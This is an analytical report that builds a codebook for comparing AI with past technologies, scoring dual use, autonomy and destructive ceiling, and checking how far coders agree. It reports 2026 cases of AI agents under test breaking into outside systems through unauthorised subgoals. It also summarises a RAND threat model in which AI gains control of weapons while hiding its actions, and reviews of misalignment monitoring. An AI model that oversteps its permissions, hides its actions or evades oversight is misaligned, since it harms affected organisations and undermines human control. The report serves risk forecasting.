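The internet's code is the least certain. In their quick codes, Vaynman and Volpe rate communication in general as easy to distinguish, and a coder who applied that rating to the internet would give it a 2. Nuclear technology as a whole, including reactors, also gets a 2, though a coder without this rule might have chosen a 3.

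AI scores a 3 if the coder thinks armed forces still use general-purpose models for only a few tasks, and a 4 if the coder thinks they already use them widely. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors partnering with leading AI companies and building AI into command systems, so a 4 is the better score for any forecast more than a year or two ahead.

On this scale, AI is three or four points away from nuclear weapons and no more than one from everything else in the set, although scholars often cite dual use as a reason to compare AI with nuclear technology. The code measures only how thoroughly civilian and military uses mix. Electricity, which is not a weapon, scores as high as encryption. Any help that AI gives to people making biological weapons counts towards its destructive ceiling instead. Because the rule comes from a theory about states, it is a better guide to whether governments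 can agree on limits than to what a criminal might do with a downloaded model.

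## Scoring autonomy

The attributes scored so far treat AI as something people use. Autonomy is how much a system chooses and does without people. The historical technologies offer little basis for comparison, because electricity, encryption and nuclear weapons do nothing until a person acts.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of such a scale serving as a basis for regulation. AI agents are systems that take actions such as browsing websites or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for them, based on the role left to the user.

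| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it meets a blocker or needs a consequential action signed off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

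The paper illustrates the levels with a single request for a report on generative AI's economic impact. At level 1, the user runs the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises documents. At level 5, the agent finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers the finished report. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

These levels measure only how little the user does, so a thermostat would reach level 5. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A forecaster needs a code that covers both, because an unsupervised system is worrying mainly if it has many actions to choose from.

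The Phalanx gun, which marked the top of the 0-to-4 scale, is a bad anchor for the same reason. It chooses only which incoming threat to shoot at. If that rates a 4, a system that plans for months can't score any higher. No technology can anchor the top of the scale, so the revised version uses a company as the anchor there.

| Code | What the system does between human decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
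| 0 | Nothing of its own | Electricity |
| 1 | Gives one response to each trigger or request | A thermostat, or a chatbot without tools |
| 2 | Chooses its own actions within one narrow task | The Phalanx |
| 3 | Breaks a goal into its own subgoals and pursues them for hours or days | A coding agent on a long job |
| 4 | Sets its own subgoals for months or years, across many activities | A company |

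### What a system can do and what its users allow

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent that has to ask before every action still has low autonomy.

A proposed "assisted evaluation" would measure how much autonomy an agent can handle. The tester first runs the agent alone. If it misses the pass mark, the tester adds a person who approves steps, then one who gives advice, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 80 percent, an agent that scores 65 percent alone and 84 percent with approvals gets level 4. A hospital could still run that agent at level 1, which gives people more control.

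Someone forecasting economic change should mostly score the autonomy that users grant, since the labour saved depends on what people hand over. For catastrophe, the autonomy a system is capable of matters more, because a single reckless user can grant all of it. The difference between granted and possible autonomy can also be small. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval to start earning money poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that needs none.

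### Precedents with a score above zero

A high autonomy score for AI is hard to use because so few historical technologies share it. The usual candidates are below, though the last two aren't technologies in the ordinary sense.

| Candidate | Code | What it shares with AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic control systems | 1 to 2 | They act faster than people can check | Engineers specify nearly everything they do |
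| Landmines | 1 | They stay active after the people who laid them have gone | They can't learn, move or plan |
| Self-replicating organisms | 2 | They can spread beyond recall | They don't plan, and nobody gave them a task |
| Domesticated animals | 2 to 3 | People shape their behaviour by training and selection, with imperfect results | They plan less well than their owners, and nobody can copy a trained one |
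| Companies | 4 | They pursue broad goals through subgoals of their own, under competitive pressure | They consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing |

Automatic systems have caused harm that nobody ordered. In August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. But the software was repeating one mistake, and it stopped when people turned it off.

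Organisms are a better guide to what happens when nobody can turn something off. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across much of northern Australia. The Morris worm of 1988 is a milder case from software. A graduate student released this self-copying program onto the internet, and it disabled thousands of computers, apparently far more than he intended. Both cases are relevant to AI that can copy itself, but neither involves a system that plans ways around obstacles.

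Companies come closest to a real 4. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with its own army. The British Crown did not take over until 1858. The company dramatically outgrew the authority it started with, but it is not a representative example. Most companies never raise an army, and a forecaster estimating a base rate would have to count them too.

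### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence on what AI agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR gets it by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures, which in simplified form is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

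Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of success on three-hour tasks, but a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about seven minutes (12 hours / 99). The 99 percent horizon would probably matter most to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, but METR doesn't report it, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

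METR says the measure reflects task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. The measure also averages very uneven results. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

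In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert had predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

The measure was running out of hard tasks by then. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities, but still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects of several weeks. On an open-ended task, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures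 of success to focus on. METR (2026) later found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had improved on this task from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

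Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a codebook that awards a point for every tenfold increase would score the two equally.

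Horizons are much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September with data on OpenAI's in-house tasks. It puts the ratio at 133, which implies an in-house horizon of about 12 minutes. Most of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The ratio falls to about 15 if the in-house horizon is compared with the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured in May, though this still compares different companies' models. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The evidence supports a 3 for the best agents on software tasks with clear goals, and a lower score for most office work.

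### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 some agents also took actions that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's report of another breach that month, in which agents under test gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

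These incidents don't fit well in a codebook with separate entries for capability and permission, because the agents exercised autonomy that OpenAI had not granted them. The testers gave the agents a goal, and the agents seem to have pursued it through a subgoal that the testers would have forbidden, which fits a 3. Their behavior falls short of a 4 because they were taking a test, not running many activities for months.

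The test setups can explain much of this, since a properly isolated agent can't reach an outside system. But many agents need internet access for ordinary work, so a forecaster can't count on isolation to keep a capable agent below a 3.

### Is "technology" the wrong category?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to visions of AI that "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In their view, people decide how much control to give AI, and institutions can limit that control. Feng and colleagues sketch one way to do this, in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings.

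The opposing view is that autonomy will rise with capability because supervision takes too much time. Suppose an agent needs 20 one-minute steps to finish a job, and a person takes five minutes to approve each step. The job takes 120 minutes with approvals and 20 without, so a firm that drops them is six times faster, and its advantage grows as agents speed up. Keeping the approvals may not help much. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve everything, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea of AI as "merely a new tool" that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

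If that is right, the relevant precedents are other agents, such as companies, or a species that meets a more capable one. The species comparison is more frightening but weaker, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and reproduce, whereas developers train AI on tasks and can retrain it. The July agents show that training on tasks can produce unwanted subgoals, but breaking into a computer during a test is very different from having a drive to reproduce.

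In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's side and the AI 2027 forecasters agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, including operating autonomously. They also agree that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They disagree about when strong AGI will arrive and whether developers can build it without slow feedback from the real world.

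They both expected that even in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently, but Claude's 3-SAT algorithm proved that wrong in October 2026. They also thought AI might still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, which looks quite plausible given Hong's results. For now I'd score AI as a technology, and also compare it with companies when a forecast gives it a 4 for autonomy.

### Codes for autonomy

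| Technology | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | It chooses nothing |
| Encryption | 0 | It transforms data when a person or program calls for it |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | People decide whether and where to use them |
| Internet | 1 | Routers redirect traffic automatically, by rules that people wrote |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | Some engineered organisms can reproduce unaided, though most stay under human management |
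| AI | 1 to 3 | 1 for a chatbot that only answers, 3 for the most capable agents |

Economic forecasters should try autonomy scores of both 1 and 2, because they average over actual use. For forecasts of catastrophe, the score is 3, because it is based on the most dangerous use. A score of 4 requires a forecast year and evidence that agents can manage open-ended work for months. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

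Raising AI's autonomy score from 1 to 3 puts AI two points further from all five past technologies, so the change cannot affect which of them is closest. The ranking would therefore not reflect a forecaster's view that autonomy is the most important thing about AI. Adding companies to the comparison set would make the score matter to the ranking, since an AI scored 3 is only one point away from them on this attribute.

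## Scoring the destructive ceiling

How much a system's autonomy matters depends on how much damage it could do. The destructive ceiling is the hardest attribute to score for AI, because the worst harm hasn't happened.

### Ceiling, expected harm and harm so far

Ranking technologies by their destructive ceiling can give the opposite order from ranking them by the harm they have done so far. Electricity, for example, has done more harm than nuclear weapons, though its destructive ceiling is lower. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to about 210,000. In recent years, India has recorded more than 10,000 deaths a year from electrocution. At that rate, electrical accidents in India alone would match the death toll of both bombs in about two decades.

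Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Ten percent of humanity is about 820 million people, so the expected deaths are at least 16 million in the slow case and 82 million in the rapid one. The minimum size of the disaster is the same in both cases, so a coder who raises AI's ceiling because a disaster has become more likely is scoring expected harm.

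### A scale in deaths

The two ends of the 0-to-4 scale already have anchors, electricity and nuclear weapons. Orders of magnitude can fill in the rest.

| Code | Deaths in the worst plausible event | An event of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 1,000 | A bad factory fire |
| 1 | 1,000 to 100,000 | The chemical leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 |
| 2 | 100,000 to 10 million | Hiroshima and Nagasaki together |
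| 3 | 10 million to 1 billion | The influenza pandemic of 1918 |
| 4 | More than 1 billion | None so far |

An event includes every death that follows from one cause within five years, the period used in the forecasting question. Deaths from a famine caused by a war therefore count toward the same event as the war, but deaths from separate electrocutions are not added together. A coder who thinks a technology could kill everyone writes "4+", the same notation used for generality.

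Codes 1 to 3 each cover a hundredfold range of deaths, so a one-point difference can represent a few thousand deaths between 0 and 1 but billions between 3 and 4. The codes work for finding a nearest neighbour, but anyone calculating expected harm has to use the number of deaths instead. The scale also counts only deaths, so an AI system that permanently took power from people without killing them would score 0. A coder who considers that a catastrophe has to record it separately.

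"Plausible" also needs a rule, because otherwise scores will depend on how severe an event each scorer can imagine. Each code can carry one of three labels. "Observed" means that an event of that size has happened, "modelled" means that someone has calculated it from measured quantities, and "argued" means that someone has described how it could happen but could not calculate it.

### Nuclear weapons

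The two bombs of 1945 support an observed code of 2. Any higher code relies on models, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since.

Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known recent estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their largest case, the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads and kill about 360 million people directly, which scores 3. The burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, which blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail. More than 5 billion people starve within about two years, assuming countries stop trading food. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

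The amount of soot that would reach the upper atmosphere is disputed. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause severe global cooling. Critics replied that the simulated fires had too little fuel to represent a dense city. But even if famine after the American–Russian war killed only a fifth as many people as Xia and colleagues estimate, it would kill a billion, which is still enough for the top code.

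Nuclear weapons therefore get a 4 (modelled) rather than a 4+. Vermeer led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that his team concluded some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads.

### Biological agents

Natural pandemics set a lower bound on how destructive disease can be. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17 million to 100 million deaths. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years. All three receive an observed score of 3. A disease that killed a third of today's population would score 4, but antibiotics can now cure plague.

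The recorded death toll from biological weapons is much smaller. An anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five. So the floor applies to pathogens in general, and someone who makes a weapon from one may fall far short of it.

People disagree most about engineered pathogens. Vermeer's team at RAND judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects. Sceptics can point out that nobody is known to have built anything close, and that a disease which kills quickly has less time to spread. Others can reply that natural selection favours spreading over killing, so natural diseases are a poor guide to what someone could design to kill. Neither side has a calculation like the one for nuclear famine. A 3 for genetic engineering is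 cautious but defensible, and a coder who accepts the RAND judgement would give it a 4, argued.

### Harm AI could do directly

AI could cause mass harm by doing the damage itself, by helping people use other weapons, or by escaping human control.

An AI system can do direct harm when it runs or attacks something people depend on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 70 percent, and the public said 35 percent. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts also gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, which implies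 a chance of about 31 percent by then (0.62 × 0.5).

These are high probabilities of a fairly small disaster. An event that killed 50 people would score 0, and so would $100 billion of damage without any deaths. The forecast matters to insurers and regulators but is little help in determining AI's destructive ceiling.

AI agents broke into real systems in 2026. A similar intrusion into hospitals, water supplies or power networks could plausibly kill thousands of people, which supports a code of 1 (argued). Much higher codes for direct harm usually assume that AI sets off something else that kills, such as a nuclear arsenal.

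### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on AI as an assistant. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

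Four people with access to the models (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of participants to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

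The participants were beginners using mid-2025 models. They had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The more important limit for scoring is that they measured how many people could complete the tasks, whereas the ceiling is how much harm the most capable person could do.

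### Counting the same deaths twice

If AI helps someone make a pathogen that kills 100 million people, a coder may give AI a 3 because genetic engineering has a 3. The same deaths then count toward both scores, and AI looks more like genetic engineering partly because the coder copied its score.

Forecasters also face this problem. In the rapid-progress case, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent in the slow case. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. That may be true, but adding an estimate of AI risk to a separate estimate of pandemic risk would count twice any pandemic that starts with AI's help.

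A coder can avoid this by scoring only what AI adds:

1. Compare the worst event that people could cause with AI's help and the worst they could cause without it. The difference in deaths gives AI's code for this route.
2. If the difference is small, record how many more actors could cause the event, and use that number to forecast its probability.

In an invented example, ten groups can make a pathogen that would kill 100 million people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release, if the groups act independently, is:

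1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent a year

AI then raises the number of groups to a hundred without making the pathogen any worse:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent a year

AI has not raised the ceiling, but expected deaths have risen from about 1 million a year to at least 9.5 million. If AI had instead let one group design a pathogen that killed 3 billion people, the added harm would be 2.9 billion deaths and the code would be 4.

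Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons fit the two steps fairly well. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which adds to the number of possible actors. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, which could also increase the harm. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

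The CB-1 decision seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, but it covers models about a year newer. Dario Amodei also said in October that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", according to a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Some likely users are also trained scientists, who can spot wrong answers that would mislead a novice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

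Safeguards affect the likelihood of an attack but not the destructive ceiling. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in the filters that Anthropic did not notice at the time. The company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A forecaster should raise the probability of misuse for those months and keep the ceiling code unchanged.

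The atomic bomb shows a weakness in the scoring rule. On the night of 9 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. Five months later, one bomb from a single aircraft killed a similar number at Hiroshima. A coder who compared the two attacks that August would have found almost no added harm, because the bomb had mainly made destruction easier. Within two decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of much larger weapons. A technology that adds little harm but lets many more actors cause it therefore needs to be rescored soon.

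### Loss of human control

In the third route, AI pursues a goal that people don't want, and they can't stop it. Vermeer's team at RAND tested the extreme version in 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

| Means | The team's conclusion |
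|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered pathogens | A plausible extinction threat if AI could also reach isolated communities |
| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat, because people would move to habitable places |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Could make Earth uninhabitable if AI secretly arranged production on an enormous scale |

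To carry out any of these plans, an AI would have to acquire the aim of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after the society that maintains it collapses. The team concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

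All four means belong to other technologies, so the double-counting rule applies here as well. AI's distinctive contribution would be persistence. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that hunted down the survivors would add fewer than a million deaths to about 8 billion. That difference is too small to change an order-of-magnitude score, but the scale includes a 4+ because it determines whether humanity has a future.

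Evidence about present models comes mostly from their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) METR assessed this argument in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

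Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Some examples that the public version omits made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review supports a low code for the AI of July 2026, but it gives little reason to expect the same of later systems, because the risk stays low only while capabilities remain limited. Better measurements may take a while. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that developers' training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

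### Is an undemonstrated ceiling speculation?

Sceptics object that a high ceiling score for AI is speculative until someone demonstrates how AI would cause so much harm. The usual reply is that a coder who waited for a demonstration would have scored nuclear weapons 0 until July 1945, the month before Hiroshima.

The reply is right about demonstration but leaves out how much physicists already knew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction that same year, but did not know which element could sustain one. By 1939 physicists had discovered fission and measured the neutrons it releases. In 1940, five years before anyone built a bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that one might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. Their figure was far too low, but it was based on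 a known mechanism, and other physicists could check and correct it.

AI-assisted pathogens are near 1940 by this comparison, because the biology is real and the argument is over how much AI helps. Loss of control looks closer to 1933. The agents that broke out of their tests pursued unwanted subgoals, which is one part of the mechanism, but nobody can calculate how capable a system would have to be to carry out the rest.

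Szilard's story is famous because he turned out to be right. Electric death rays never arrived, and none of the roughly ninety feared inventions that Freitas-Groff counted has ended humanity. So although the nuclear precedent shows that the lack of a demonstration doesn't justify a ceiling of 0, it isn't evidence that a feared technology probably deserves a 4.

Calculation can also lower a ceiling score. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have meant a 4+. His colleagues worked through the reactions and found that the fire would not sustain itself. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for loss of control, so a coder cannot reliably confirm or rule out a 4+ for future AI. Until somebody can, a 4+ for AI can only be labeled "argued".

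### Codes for destructive ceiling

| Technology | Code | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | Modelled | Famine after a large war could kill billions |
| Genetic engineering | 3 | Argued | An engineered pathogen could plausibly match the worst natural pandemics |
| Internet | 1 | Argued | An attack on hospitals or power networks could kill thousands |
| Electricity | 0 | Observed | Shocks and fires kill few people at a time |
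| Encryption | 0 | Observed | It can hide an attacker's plans but does no damage itself |
| AI | 1 to 4 | Argued | 1 for direct harm by present systems, 4 for future systems that design worse weapons or escape control |

Electricity's score of 0 holds only if coders exclude power stations and dams. The 1975 collapse of Banqiao and other dams in China killed tens of thousands of people, but those dams were also meant to control floods, and the water caused the deaths, not electricity.

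For AI in late 2026, the rule gives a 1, because the published evidence shows more people able to make known weapons but no new weapon that is worse. A coder who ignores the rule and assigns AI the ceiling of known pathogens would give it a 3. For a stated future year, a 4 requires a reason to expect that AI will pass something like CB-2 or escape human control, and a 4+ requires a reason to expect all four capabilities that Vermeer's team identified.

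## Checking whether coders agree

AI's code is a range on most attributes, and for destructive ceiling it runs from 1 to 4. Nobody has yet checked inter-coder reliability, the extent to which independent coders using the same rules give the same codes to the same cases. If it is low, AI's nearest neighbour depends on who did the scoring.

### Pilot, code, discuss, recode

A reliability check usually goes like this:

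1. Coders try the codebook on a few technologies outside the comparison set, and its editors rewrite any rule that people read in different ways.
2. Each coder scores every technology alone and writes down the evidence for each code.
3. Someone calculates a reliability statistic for each attribute from these first codes.
4. The coders discuss the cases on which they differed.
5. They recode those cases and keep both sets of codes.

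Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions, has used most of these steps on a large scale. In its 2011 pilot, more than 120 experts coded twelve countries, an easy one and a hard one from each of six regions. They produced about 450,000 ratings, and the project revised its questions as a result. A pilot for a technology codebook could pair an easy case such as railways with a hard one such as drones.

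Careful vetting can still miss ambiguous questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of AI forecasts, known as LEAP, whose organisers had to throw out a question about AI in school classrooms because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

The agreement statistic has to be calculated from the first codes, because coders who have heard a colleague's score may adjust their own towards it. Delphi studies deliberately give up some of this independence, typically by having experts answer again after seeing the group's answers. This is a good way to pool knowledge, but the procedure itself produces part of the final agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts that covered only AI's risks.

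When coders discuss a disagreement, one may change a code after learning of missed evidence, after realizing they misread a rule, or just to end the argument. Only the first two reasons improve the codes, so coders should record why they made each change. If the discussion leads to a new rule, new coders have to test it, since the original coders already know which answer the group settled on.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

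The simplest statistic is the percentage of cases on which coders agree, but it flatters a codebook that gives nearly everything the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the coders agree perfectly and 0 if they do no better than chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing scores, which helps if a nuclear historian declines to score encryption. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it for one variable at a time, so a codebook with six attributes needs six alphas.

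Suppose two coders score the destructive ceiling of each technology in the comparison set and of AI in 2030. They agree about every past technology, but Coder A expects AI to do only direct harm, while Coder B expects it to design worse pathogens than people can.

| Technology | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 0 |
| Encryption | 0 | 0 |
| Internet | 1 | 1 |
| Genetic engineering | 3 | 3 |
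| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 4 |
| AI in 2030 | 1 | 4 |

For ordered scores, the steps on the scale may not be equal, so alpha bases the distance between two scores on how many codes in the table lie between them. For the distance from 1 to 4, the table has three 1s, no 2s, two 3s and three 4s, which makes eight codes. Subtracting half of the codes at the two ends, (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, gives a distance of 5, and its square is 25.

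Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between the two codes for the same technology. Five technologies contribute nothing and AI contributes 25:

observed disagreement = 25 / 6 ≈ 4.17

Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two of the twelve codes, whichever technologies they belong to. There are 66 possible pairs. Thirteen of them match and contribute nothing, and the other 53 are as follows:

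| Scores in the pair | Number of pairs | Squared distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 12 | 12.25 | 147 |
| 0 and 3 | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| 0 and 4 | 12 | 72.25 | 867 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 6.25 | 37.5 |

The products add up to 1,602, so:

expected disagreement = 1,602 / 66 ≈ 24.27

α = 1 − (4.17 / 24.27) ≈ 0.83

If the coders instead treated the steps as equal and squared the differences between scores, alpha would be 0.74. A nearest-neighbour calculation also treats the steps as equal, because it adds up the differences between scores, so a forecaster might want to see both alphas.

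### How easy cases hide a split over AI

An alpha of 0.83 is above the usual minimums. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) uses Krippendorff's rule against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67, and some researchers require at least 0.7. But the two coders are three points apart on AI, the only technology whose code the forecaster didn't already know.

The statistic can also cover part of a dataset, even a single case, as Krippendorff points out elsewhere. Keeping the same expected disagreement, alpha for the five past technologies is 1, and for AI it is:

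1 − (25 / 24.27) ≈ −0.03

The coders' scores for AI agreed slightly less than two codes drawn at random from the table would. They could raise the overall alpha to 0.91 without resolving any of their disagreements about AI, by adding five more past technologies with the same spread of scores and agreeing on all of them.

Electricity and nuclear weapons cause a further problem because they are the anchors for this attribute. The codebook tells coders that electricity is a 0 and nuclear weapons are a 4, so agreement on these two shows only that coders followed the codebook. Recalculating alpha with only the other four technologies lowers it to 0.64, below the threshold.

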